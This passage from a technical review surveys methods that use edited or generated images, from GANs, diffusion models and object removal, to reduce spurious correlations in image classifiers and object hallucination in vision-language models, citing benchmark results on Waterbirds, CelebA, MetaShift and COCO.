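Reddy and colleagues tested the CGN on data that do not fit its three factors. They modified the digits so that, in training, 0 to 4 always had thin strokes and 5 to 9 always had thick ones. On the version with coloured ink, adding CGN images gave 42.2% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training and 65.6% for their own method. Stroke thickness is part of the mask, so the CGN presumably cannot vary it without changing the digit.

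Reddy and colleagues also tried the CGN on CelebA. Accuracy on blond men was 69.3%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary training, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. A face cannot be split into shape, texture and background in a way that separates hair colour from gender. The comparison used only 1,000 CGN images, but they report that adding more reduced accuracy further. They developed a rival method, and may not have tuned the CGN as carefully as their own.

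### Separating factors inside diffusion models

Later methods try to find the factors in a network's internal representation instead of fixing them beforehand. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, start from an actual photograph. A frozen pretrained network, such as CLIP, converts it into a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding. They express $z$ as a sum of separate directions, where $c_k$ is the amount of direction $v_k$ in this photograph. Reversing one direction gives a new embedding:

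$$z' = z - 2c_k v_k.$$

A diffusion model then generates an image from $z'$, starting from noise recovered from the original photograph, which helps preserve details that the edit should not change. The directions can come from attribute labels. If there are no labels, Bender and Morik use the directions in which the embeddings vary most, though these may not correspond to anything a person would name.

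As in the checking procedure described earlier, they train only on edited images that keep their original core feature. They tested this on two datasets in which the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of training images. In one, the label is the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. On this dataset, accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 51.1% to 91.9%, while GroupDRO reached 61.3% and DFR 52.1%. But the network that supplied the embeddings had been trained on the true values of the square's position and both brightnesses, so the method did not have to discover these factors itself.

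On CelebA, with CLIP embeddings, the gain was much smaller. Average group accuracy rose from 74.3% to 78.3%, compared with 77.5% for DFR and 73.0% for GroupDRO. Bender and Morik do not report accuracy for the worst group, which may not have improved even though the average did. Their method's clearest advantage is speed. It makes about 12 edited faces per second, while SCE, an earlier method that gave slightly better corrections, takes roughly 50 seconds per face.

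#### Using the factors to label groups

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, use a diffusion model to separate factors but do not train the classifier on the images it generates. The model learns to reconstruct each photograph from a small set of "concept tokens", each meant to capture one attribute. On CelebA, replacing one token with one from another person's photograph changed the apparent gender of the face while largely preserving pose and other details.

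To find the spurious tokens, they train a simple classifier on all the tokens and select the photographs it classifies most confidently, which they assume contain the easy, spurious features. They average each token over the selected photographs in each class, then pick the tokens that most strongly influence the classifier in both classes. They use those tokens to estimate the value of the spurious feature in every training photograph, and hence the photograph's group. GroupDRO can then use these estimated groups, so the training set doesn't need group labels.

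The final classifier has two branches on top of a frozen vision transformer. One predicts the class and the other predicts the estimated spurious feature. Before the class branch makes a prediction, the method removes from its features $h$ every direction that the other branch's output layer uses:

$$\tilde{h} = (I - BB^{\top})\,h,$$

where the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. It does the same in reverse for the spurious branch, so that each keeps only what the other does not need.

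Zhao and colleagues also add group estimates from XRM, an earlier method that infers groups from a classifier's behaviour. Their worst-group accuracies show how much each part contributes:

| Parts used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Groups from tokens | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% |
| Groups from XRM | 86.3% | 84.6% | 74.9% |
| Groups from tokens and XRM | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
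| Groups from tokens and XRM, plus two branches | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

On their own, groups from the diffusion model are about as useful as groups from XRM, which needs no diffusion model. Adding them to XRM's groups helps little on Waterbirds but more on CelebA and MetaShift. (This version of MetaShift has cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, unlike the version with shelves.) The tokens are least reliable in the rarest CelebA group, apparently blond men, where they matter most. They gave the correct gender for only 50.3% of that group's training photographs.

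Zhao and colleagues describe their method as working without group labels, but they choose the final version of each classifier by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires such labels. They use the diffusion model to decide which existing photographs should count for more, so the method is a form of reweighting.

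## Diffusion models that produce the missing combinations

A generator trained only on the biased photographs has few or no examples of the missing combinations to learn from. CelebA's training set has just 1,387 blond men, and MetaShift's has no cats with bikes. Large text-to-image models are trained on enormous collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, so they can supply combinations that a small dataset lacks. Earlier work on editing faces did not have this outside source of images.

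### Editing faces inside a GAN

In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020), Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky used a GAN trained on CelebA to generate 10,000 faces, each from a list of 512 random numbers. They labelled the faces with ordinary classifiers and fitted a flat boundary between the lists that produce glasses, for example, and those that do not. Moving a list across this boundary adds glasses to the face, but it may also add a hat, because people in the training photographs often wear the two together.

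To change the glasses alone, they needed a second boundary for hats. Let $w_g$ and $w_t$ be the directions at right angles to the boundaries for glasses and hats, both of length 1, and let $b_g$ be the offset of the glasses boundary. The edited list is

$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g^{\top} z + b_g}{1-(w_g^{\top} w_t)^2}\,\big(w_g - (w_g^{\top} w_t)\,w_t\big).$$

The final bracket is the glasses direction minus the part that would also affect the hat. The fraction makes the step just long enough to reverse the glasses score. The step gets longer as the two directions become more alike. If $w_g^{\top} w_t$ is 0.6, the edit moves 1.25 times as far as a plain move along $w_g$, and at 0.9 it moves 2.3 times as far. A long step may end at a list that does not produce a convincing face.

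Ramaswamy and colleagues added 160,000 pairs of generated faces, each an original and an edited version, to the 162,770 training photographs. They trained classifiers for attributes such as smiling and blond hair, and compared how often the classifiers missed the attribute in men and in women. The average difference was 16.1 percentage points with the pairs and 19.7 with only the unedited face from each pair. Adding only the unedited faces made the classifiers less fair than adding no generated images.

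The method works worst when the training data is heavily skewed, which is when it is most needed. Women make up 94% of the blond people in CelebA, and the boundary for blond hair was far less accurate for men. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks blond people above others, was 82.7% for women and 19.8% for men. In another test, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a new GAN on a dataset in which 90% of the people with high cheekbones had the same gender label. The difference in missed cases was 31.3 points without generated faces and 32.9 with them, a change within the margin of error.

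### Why a prompt is not enough

Prompting a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion for the missing group is the obvious approach, but it often fails. When Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked for a waterbird on land in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, more than half of the pictures contained water, even when "water" was listed as something to leave out. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023), in *ASPIRE*, found that dog sleds usually came with dogs even when the prompt said "without a dog". The web images these models learn from have spurious correlations of their own. More varied training data doesn't fully solve the problem. *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) found that standard diffusion models fail to treat attributes as independent even after training on every combination,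 and do much worse when some are missing.

The generated pictures also look different from those in the dataset. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto scenes, while Stable Diffusion produces images that look like polished photographs. Luo and colleagues doubled the Waterbirds training set by adding pictures generated from the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name. Worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5%.

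Basu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the dataset with DreamBooth, which links a new word to a small set of example pictures. Because one word cannot easily cover a varied group, they also tried Clustered DreamBooth, which divides each known group into clusters of similar images and fine-tunes a separate model for each cluster. They used three clusters per group for Waterbirds and 20 for CelebA. They generated 5,000 images per group and kept the 75% that CLIP rated closest to the class name and to the group's real photographs. They trained the classifier on these images, then refitted its last layer on real ones.

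They also tested versions of the datasets in which only 0.1% of the training images broke the usual link. The minority groups were then too small to fine-tune a model on, so they took the model fine-tuned on images of waterbirds on water and prompted it to generate waterbirds on land. The model had learned the birds' appearance from the dataset but had to rely on its earlier training to place them on land.

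| Source of generated images | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace | Waterbirds, 0.1% exceptions | CelebA, 0.1% exceptions | UTKFace, 0.1% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning | 74.6% | 76.4% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3% | 82.1% | 57.9% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 60.5% |

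These are worst-group accuracies. UTKFace is a set of faces, with gender as the label and age as the spurious feature. Clustering made little difference for birds but a large one for UTKFace, where a single model generated girls within a narrow range of ages and ethnicities. With few exceptions to learn from, Clustered DreamBooth did worse on UTKFace than Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning. Basu and colleagues found that some of the pictures meant to show girls showed boys, and others did not resemble the dataset. The number of images mattered much less than their content. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 87.8% with 5,000 generated images in total and 88.8% with 20,000.

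Clustered DreamBooth relies on people to label the groups. Other designs differ in what they keep from the original photograph, and in who or what has to identify the spurious feature:

| Design | Kept from the photograph | Generated | How the spurious feature is identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered DreamBooth | Nothing | Whole picture | A person labels the groups |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | Background | Object | A person names the object, and everything else counts as potentially spurious |
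| Yadav and colleagues | Object | Background | A person labels the groups and writes prompts for new backgrounds |
| ASPIRE | Nothing in the final images | Whole picture | A language model lists candidates, and the classifier's errors select among them |
| SAGE | Nothing | Whole picture | An algorithm clusters similar images |

Only Diffusion Driven Balancing and the method of Yadav et al. produce counterfactual images in the strict sense, because the other three designs do not add edited versions of particular photographs.

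### Repainting the object

Parast, Azam and Akhtar's Diffusion Driven Balancing (*DDB*, 2025) can turn a landbird on land into a waterbird on land. This is the riskier kind of edit described earlier, since it changes both the bird and the label.

The word "waterbird" is too imprecise a prompt for the generator, because the dataset uses it for a fixed list of species. Parast and colleagues therefore use textual inversion. A text-to-image model converts each word of a prompt into a vector of numbers, and textual inversion learns a vector for a new token from example pictures without changing the model. The token then represents the birds that the dataset labels "waterbird".

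Next, a segmentation model that accepts text finds the object to replace and returns a mask $m$. Masked noising limits the change to that area. In its general form, it turns the original image $x_0$ into

$$x_t = (1-m)\odot x_0 + m \odot \big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. Outside the mask, the image stays as it was. Inside, the old bird fades into noise, and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, guided by the token for the new class. If $\alpha_t$ is still large at the start, much of the old bird's shape and colour survives. If it is close to 0, the model draws the new bird almost from scratch.

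Any of these steps can fail, so Parast and colleagues use the ERM classifier's predicted probabilities for each generated picture, together with an attribution score, to discard pictures whose new content has too little influence on the prediction.

A classifier that relies on backgrounds can still be useful for checking the pictures, because such networks often recognise the bird well, as the tests on plain grey backgrounds showed. The check may also remove the less obvious birds, even though those would be useful for training.

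Published worst-group accuracies for the full method differ. Luo and colleagues list 93.0% on Waterbirds and 85.8% on CelebA, but Yadav and colleagues list only 88.4% on Waterbirds. Yadav and colleagues also object that keeping the original backgrounds can preserve spurious clues. This objection seems weak if enough objects change class, because a forest that appears once behind a landbird and once behind a waterbird carries no information about the label.

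### Repainting the background

Yadav and colleagues keep the bird and generate new surroundings:

1. Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a text description, draws a box around the bird. Segment Anything, a segmentation model, turns the box into a mask.
2. FLUX.1-Fill, a diffusion model for filling in parts of pictures, replaces everything outside the mask. It does this four times, with prompts for an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain landscape and a forest floor.
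3. The program pastes the original bird back on top, using a slightly smaller mask with a blurred edge.
4. Grounding DINO searches the new picture for the bird, and the program discards the picture if it finds none.

Each bird then appears on two water backgrounds and two land backgrounds as well as its original one. This lowers the agreement between background and label from 95% to 59%, according to the formula given earlier for adding copies with random backgrounds, so a classifier could still gain a little from using the background.

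#### Matching the versions of each bird

Before teaching the network any labels, Yadav and colleagues train it to represent all generated versions of the same bird in the same way. They pick two versions of each bird in a batch, and the network converts them into vectors $z_u$ and $z_v$. The loss for the first version is

$$L_u = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_u, z_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n \neq u} \exp\big(s(z_u, z_n)/\tau\big)},$$

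where $s$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.2, and the sum covers all the other pictures in the batch. The loss falls when the two versions of a bird have similar vectors and different birds have dissimilar ones.

A network that encodes the forest in its vectors does badly on both counts, because it places a bird in the forest far from the same bird on the ocean and close to other birds in forests. The training thus pushes the network towards the counterfactual invariance defined earlier, though in the internal representation and not directly in the predicted label. It also pushes two different mallards apart, because this stage does not use labels.

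They then add a classification layer and train on the labels for six passes through the data. The first two passes give every group equal weight, and the other four use GroupDRO. The early layers learn at a tenth of the rate of the classification layer, so that they change little. Leaving out one part at a time on Waterbirds gave these results:

| Version | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
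|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% | 95.4% |
| Without matching the versions | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Without the two equal-weight passes | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| Without separate learning rates | 85.8% | 92.2% |
| Ordinary training on the original images | 70.8% | 91.6% |

Matching the versions adds 2.9 points, which supports the argument that generated images are more useful when training also uses information about which ones show the same object. But both training settings have a larger effect than matching. Training without matching still used the generated images and GroupDRO, and it reached 89.6%, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for GroupDRO without the generated images. The two figures may come from different training settings, but they give no evidence that the new backgrounds help by themselves.

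This design requires the most from its user, who has to know that the background is the spurious feature, label it in every training photograph, and write prompts that cover it. For MetaShift, the prompts mention a bed, a sofa, a bench and a bicycle, the same objects that appear with the animals in the training photographs.

The benefit seems to extend to backgrounds that the prompts don't mention. Yadav and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell foxes from wolves, using prompts for grass, roads, rocks and water. They tested it on autumn scenes and dimly lit scenes, which they had deliberately left out of the prompts. Worst-group accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training.

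### Finding the spurious feature with a language model

ASPIRE is meant for datasets whose spurious features nobody has listed. It starts with training photographs that an ERM classifier labels correctly. A captioning model describes each photograph, and the language model GPT-4 picks out the background and any objects other than the labelled one. It also suggests a contrasting background. For example, GPT-4 extracts the man, the dogs and the snow from a caption about a man with two dogs and a sled in the snow, labelled "dog sled", and suggests a desert as the new background.

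Editing models then remove one object at a time or replace the background, and the classifier labels each edited picture. If the classifier mislabels a dog sled picture after the dogs are removed, ASPIRE counts the dogs as a possible spurious feature. It keeps the three most frequent candidates for each class. Textual inversion on the matching edited pictures produces a token for dog sleds without dogs, and Stable Diffusion uses that token to generate new pictures of them.

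Adding these images to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy from 74.4% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 50.5% on CelebA. The largest gain was on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with several spurious features each. Accuracy on images without those features rose from 12.6% to 50.1%, on a test set that Ghosh and colleagues assembled themselves with 25 images per class.

They also removed parts of the procedure and averaged worst-group accuracy over their datasets. The full method scored 71.8%. Training on the edited photographs without generating new ones gave 65.8%, so the extra variety seems to matter. Accuracy was 66.4% without the background edits and 70.7% without the object edits. (The paper's text states that leaving out the object edits did more harm, which contradicts its own figures.)

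The search can find only features that appear in a caption. Captions usually mention dogs and snow, but they might omit a small metal token in the corner of an X-ray. A wrong answer after an edit is also hard to interpret, because the edit may have damaged the sled.

### Letting clusters stand in for groups

SAGE, from Luo and colleagues, does not use group labels or a description of the spurious feature. It relies on the observation that a pretrained network tends to give similar features to images that share an obvious background or other spurious feature. SAGE converts every training image into a CLIP feature vector and clusters the vectors within each class, using an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. Waterbirds on land, for example, may then form their own clusters.

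Luo and colleagues give each cluster its own token and fine-tune Stable Diffusion with prompts that combine the class name and the token, so that the token comes to represent whatever distinguishes that cluster from the rest of its class. They then generate as many new images as the training set contains, choosing a cluster for each with probability inversely proportional to the cluster's size. With three clusters of 25, 100 and 500 images, about 77% of the new images would come from the smallest, 19% from the middle one and 4% from the largest.

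If the algorithm splits one kind of picture into several small clusters, each would count as rare under this rule, and together they would take too large a share of the new images. Luo and colleagues therefore compare the learned tokens and merge clusters whose tokens are very similar before calculating the shares.

They also use the generator to make the balanced set on which DFR refits the last layer, with equal numbers of images from each merged cluster, so this step needs no group labels either. The two uses contribute very different amounts to worst-group accuracy:

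| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Plus generic Stable Diffusion images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Plus images targeted at rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Original images, then last layer refitted on generated images | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Targeted images improved results on all three datasets, while generic images had little effect or made results worse. However, Luo and colleagues compared the two using a single random seed, and ordinary training on Waterbirds varied by about 4 points between runs, as much as the gain from targeted images. The gains are more believable because ASPIRE's images, which were made by a very different procedure, produced similar gains on Waterbirds and CelebA.

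On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the improvement comes from refitting the last layer. For that step, the table reports the best result from three sizes of generated set. On MetaShift, accuracy was 73.4% with six images per merged cluster but 62.6% with two, slightly below ordinary training. Without group labels, a user cannot directly tell which size is best for the worst group.

Luo and colleagues checked afterwards how well the clusters matched the true spurious features. In an average cluster, weighted by size, 93.7% of the Waterbirds images had the same kind of background. Putting all waterbirds in one cluster and all landbirds in another would already give 86%, because most birds in the images they checked are on their usual background.

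For CelebA, the figure was 98.2%, compared with 58% for one cluster per class, so the clusters separate men from women overall. But blond men make up less than 1% of the images, so the figure could be this high even if all of them were in a cluster of mostly blond women.

The match was poorest on MetaShift, at 72.5% compared with about 63% when each class is a single cluster. Targeted images still raised worst-group accuracy there by 6.1 points. Some rare clusters may differ from the others in pose or lighting rather than in the accompanying object, and extra images of those clusters could help for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature.

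## Adding and removing objects to break co-occurrence

A classifier can also rely on an object that usually appears with the one it should recognise. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels and outlines for 80 kinds of object, 99% of images with tennis rackets also contain people. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) trained a network on COCO. It detected the racket in 86.6% of racket images with people but only 41.2% of those without. When they covered the people in images with both, the network's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time.

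Unlike backgrounds, accompanying objects usually have labels of their own. A network trained on COCO has to recognize the person as well as the racket, so it cannot learn to ignore people. Accompanying objects also often overlap the target. A rectangle that hides a tennis player may hide the racket too, so Plumb and colleagues keep the racket out of the area they cover.

### Moving an object into another scene

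Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions in a picture of a living room. A leading detector of the time missed the elephant in many positions and labeled it a chair in one. The detector also missed a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, and mislabeled a chair as a couch.

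They then moved pasted objects across 29 images. At 20.6% of positions, the boxes and names of the original objects no longer matched those from before the pasting, even by a loose standard. The figure was 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others. Most of the disruption therefore came from objects being partly hidden, but some occurred without any overlap.

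Unfamiliar combinations of objects cannot explain all these errors, because similar errors occurred when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object within the same photograph. They note that the sharp edges of a cut-out may also confuse a detector.

### Training on images with objects removed

*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) removed objects instead. It enlarged each object's mask slightly and filled the hole with an inpainting network. It kept objects that covered more than 30% of the picture, because the network would have had to generate most of the scene.

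Their test compares two edits of the same photograph. Let $S_c(I)$ be the classifier's score for object $c$ in image $I$, and let $I - d$ be the image with object $d$ removed. A classifier that relies mainly on the object itself should satisfy

$$S_c(I - d) \ge S_c(I - c) \quad \text{for every other object } d.$$

A picture of a keyboard without its monitor should score higher for "keyboard" than a picture of the monitor without its keyboard. In one example, the picture with only the keyboard scored 1.99 and the picture with only the monitor scored 4.67. An ordinarily trained classifier ranked such pairs in the wrong order in 34% of cases. For computer mice it did so more than 90% of the time, although its average precision for mice was 0.88.

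Shetty and colleagues trained one classifier on the original photographs and on copies from which they had removed a randomly chosen object and its label. They trained another with an added penalty for breaking the rule. One of their test sets, UnRel, contains real photographs of objects in unusual combinations.

| Training | Average precision, COCO | Rule broken | Average precision, UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
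| Original images | 0.60 | 34% | 0.50 |
| Plus random removals | 0.61 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Plus removals and penalty | 0.60 | 25% | 0.52 |

The penalty made the classifier follow the rule more often, but random removals alone gave a better result on UnRel. The UnRel figures are stronger evidence because the rule test uses the same kind of edited images as training.

Shetty and colleagues also compared object removal with adding real data. They trained a classifier only on photographs with at least two objects, then tested it on photographs with one. Average precision was 0.58 without object removal and 0.60 with it. Training on all the photographs, including those with a single object, gave 0.62. Removal thus achieved about half the gain from adding the single-object photographs, though the full training set was also larger (39,000 images instead of 30,000).

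#### Roads without cars

They also studied segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Removing a car noticeably changed the area labelled "road" in 21% of images and the area labelled "sidewalk" in 22%. After training with removals, these figures fell to 9% and 14%. The score below is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area, on unedited photographs:

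| Training | Road, with cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Plus removals | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The choice of objects to remove mattered more here than in classification. Picking them at random lowered the average score over all categories from 0.377 to 0.320, because the program often removed beds, sofas and other large objects that are hard to paint over. The best version raised the score to 0.385. It favoured removing objects that the network already handled well, and it penalised the network for still detecting the removed object in the filled area.

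### Balancing the four groups

Random removal takes no account of how often the objects appear together. Plumb and colleagues' method, SPIRE, does. For a target such as the racket and an accompanying object such as a person, it works as follows:

1. Sort the training images into four groups: both objects, racket only, person only, and neither.
2. Remove the person from images with both, and count how often the classifier's answer about the racket changes.
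3. If it changes often, ask a user whether the dependence is spurious.
4. Add edited copies until rackets are equally common with and without people.
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set.

Suppose half of the images contain a racket, half contain a person, and a share $p$ of the images with people also contain a racket. When $p$ is above 50%, SPIRE removes either the racket or the person from some images with both, and adds either a racket or a person to some images with neither. It applies each of these four edits to a share $(2p-1)/(2p)$ of the images in the relevant group. With 200 images and $p$ = 90%, each group has 90 images, and each edit is applied to 44% of them, or 40 images.

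The table compares this with random removal, as Plumb and colleagues describe it, and with a careless way of balancing the groups that removes people from 80 images with both objects and pastes people into 80 images with neither.

| | Original | SPIRE | Random removal | Careless balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 | 90 |
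| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 | 90 |
| Share with a racket, among images with people | 90% | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Share with a racket, among images without people | 10% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Share with a racket, among images with an object removed | – | 50% | 41% | 100% |
| Share with a racket, among images with an object pasted in | – | 50% | – | 0% |

Randomly removing objects only weakens the link between rackets and people. Careless balancing breaks the link completely, but every image with a removed object then contains a racket and no image with a pasted object does. If removal leaves a grey box, the network can learn to predict "racket" from the box. SPIRE avoids this by ensuring that rackets appear in half of the images with a removed object and half of those with a pasted object.

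SPIRE's scheme still has the same loophole as opposite-background copies. Each edited image shows either a person or a racket, but not both, so a network that can detect the editing can treat a person as a sign of a racket in unedited images and of no racket in edited ones. This rule is right on 340 of the 360 images, or 94%. It may be harder to learn when only the last layer is retrained, which is how Plumb and colleagues got their best results, but their accuracy was only slightly higher than when they retrained the whole network (70.4% against 69.4%).

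Links between objects can also be negative, as when one network learned that a cat in the picture meant there was no tie. If two objects rarely appear together, SPIRE has to paste objects in to make images with both and remove objects to make images with neither. The target is then always present in images with a pasted object and always absent in images with a removed object. SPIRE still had the highest accuracy of the methods tested when the negative link was strong.

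#### What SPIRE achieved

Plumb and colleagues examined about 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO and found 29 in which removing one object changed the network's prediction about the other at least 40% of the time. Counting how often objects appear together would have missed some of these pairs. For example, people are no more common in images with toothbrushes than in COCO as a whole, but the network still relied on people to detect toothbrushes.

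They measured the results on unedited photographs, weighted so that each target was equally common with and without its companion. Average precision over the 29 pairs rose from 46.2% to 47.3%, but fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on the original mix of images. For rackets and people, it rose from 79.9% to 80.5%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. On UnRel, it rose from 38.9% to 41.3%.

The gain was far larger for telling airport runways from streets. Airplanes were the spurious feature, and removing them changed the network's prediction for 50.7% of runway images. Since removing an airplane does not turn a runway into a street, SPIRE could not balance the traces of editing. It covered every airplane with a grey box and pasted airplanes into all the other images, so grey boxes became as closely linked to runways as airplanes had been. Even so, average precision on the balanced photographs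 rose from 48.9% to 83.2%. Editing traces that predict the class do not always make the method fail, perhaps because real test photographs contain no grey boxes.

### Why insertion is harder than removal

Removing objects can separate those that usually appear together, but it cannot create a new combination, such as a cat with a tie. That requires adding the cat or the tie to an image of the other, at a believable size and position, with matching light and a shadow. Plumb and colleagues simply copied the object's pixels into another image, and they list "unusual placement" as a trace that a network might learn.

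Realistic insertion can take much more training data than removal. In *ObjectDrop* (2024), 2,500 pairs of photographs were enough to train a network to remove objects along with their shadows and reflections, but not to train one to insert them. *ObjectDrop* therefore used the removal network to make about 350,000 more examples. It removed an object and its shadow from each photograph, then pasted back only the object, so that the insertion network could learn to add the shadow.

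Removing an object can leave traces of it, because an object affects more of the picture than its mask covers. In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) found leftover shadows and fragments, such as the tail of a removed cat, and had people repair the images by hand. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes edited road scenes in which the red glare of a removed car's lights is still visible.

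A clean removal can also take away useful evidence. When Shetty and colleagues removed plants from their pots, the area labelled "pot" changed noticeably in half the images, often because the network now labelled the pot a trash can. They consider this reasonable because an empty pot looks like a trash can.

### Correcting the classifier without editing images

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) used only the original photographs in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. In their COCO training set, 2,209 images show skis with a person and only 29 show skis without one. They found such pairs by dividing the classifier's average predicted probability for an object when its companion is present by the average when the companion is absent.

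One of their methods penalises overlap between the image regions that the network uses for the two objects. The other, feature splitting, divides the network's final features in half. Only one half learns from images of skis without people, which encourages it to represent the skis themselves. Both halves learn from all other images, so the network can still use people as a clue. Images of skis without people also count about 8.7 times as much as others, so feature splitting is partly a form of reweighting.

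They compared average precision for the 20 objects that depended most on a companion:

| Training | Object without its companion | Object with its companion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 66.2% |
| Leaving out images that show both | 28.4% | 28.7% |
| Tenfold weight on objects without their companion | 30.4% | 60.8% |
| Penalising overlap | 26.4% | 64.9% |
| Feature splitting | 28.8% | 66.0% |

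Simple reweighting did best on objects without their companion but lost 5.4 points on objects with it. Feature splitting gained 4.3 points on objects without their companion and lost almost nothing on the others, but it may not be reliable elsewhere. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a reproduction study, reports that feature splitting scored lower than ordinary training for at least ten pairs of animal attributes when the usual companion attribute was absent. In Plumb and colleagues' test on all of COCO, feature splitting lowered average precision on the balanced photographs from 46.2% to 44.7%, while SPIRE raised it.

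### Objects that language models report but cannot see

Language models that accept images sometimes mention objects that are not in the image, an error known as object hallucination. This can happen when the image shows things that usually appear with the missing object, as when a model mentions a sink because the scene is a kitchen.

Moon and colleagues asked models whether an object was present in an image, then removed the object and asked again. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 was right both times in only 24.3% of cases and answered "yes" both times in 72.0%. Its ordinary accuracy over all the questions was 74.9%, which hid this failure.

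Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, covered objects in 500 COCO training images with black patches. In 49.0% of cases, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered that the object was not visible. The rate was 94.2% for the smallest Qwen2-VL model but only 64.2% for the largest, so size alone did not help. A black patch is a weaker test than a clean removal because a model might reasonably guess what is behind it.

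Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal features. These classifiers detected the missing objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for the model's own answers. As with birds on grey backgrounds, the network's features seemed to contain the right information, but its output did not fully reflect it. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted only the output layer, training it to make the model's earlier false statements less likely.

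#### Using inserted objects to correct a model

In *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026) used inserted objects to correct a model that describes images, without retraining it. GPT-3.5 added plausible but absent objects to the captions of 5,000 photographs, and a diffusion model partly redrew each photograph five times to match. The researchers gave the image-describing model the original and redrawn pictures with the original caption, and recorded how its internal features differed. They found the main directions of these differences and removed them from the features whenever the model described a new picture, just as Zhao and colleagues remove the spurious branch's directions from the class branch.

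The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 20.4% to 13.1%. A similar method that alters only text reached 15.2%, so editing the pictures seems to bring some further improvement. But the diffusion model redraws the whole picture, so some of the directions may reflect changes other than the new object.

#### Training on removed objects

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, trained models on images with objects masked out. A detector finds an object, the program masks it, and the two steps repeat until the detector finds nothing. They keep an image if the model still mentions the missing object in at least five of ten descriptions. From these descriptions they take pairs of sentences that follow the same opening text, one true ($y^+$) and one naming an absent object ($y^-$). The training loss is

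$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, v')}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x, v')} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, v')}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x, v')}\right),$$

where $v'$ is the masked image, $x$ is the preceding text, and $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities the model gives a sentence now and before this training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the true sentence becomes more likely relative to the false one.

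On a standard test, Yang and colleagues' method reduced the share of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model's descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 52.7% to 4.0%. Masking each object only once gave 9.2%, apparently because visible remnants made some of the training pairs misleading. The masked images account for little of the total improvement, since SENTINEL, an earlier method that trains on similar sentence pairs without masked images, had already reached 5.5%. The masked images helped more on Yang and colleagues' own test of masked scenes, where the rate was 68.6% originally, 38.8% with SENTINEL and 18.8% with their method. That test resembles their training data, although it uses different photographs.

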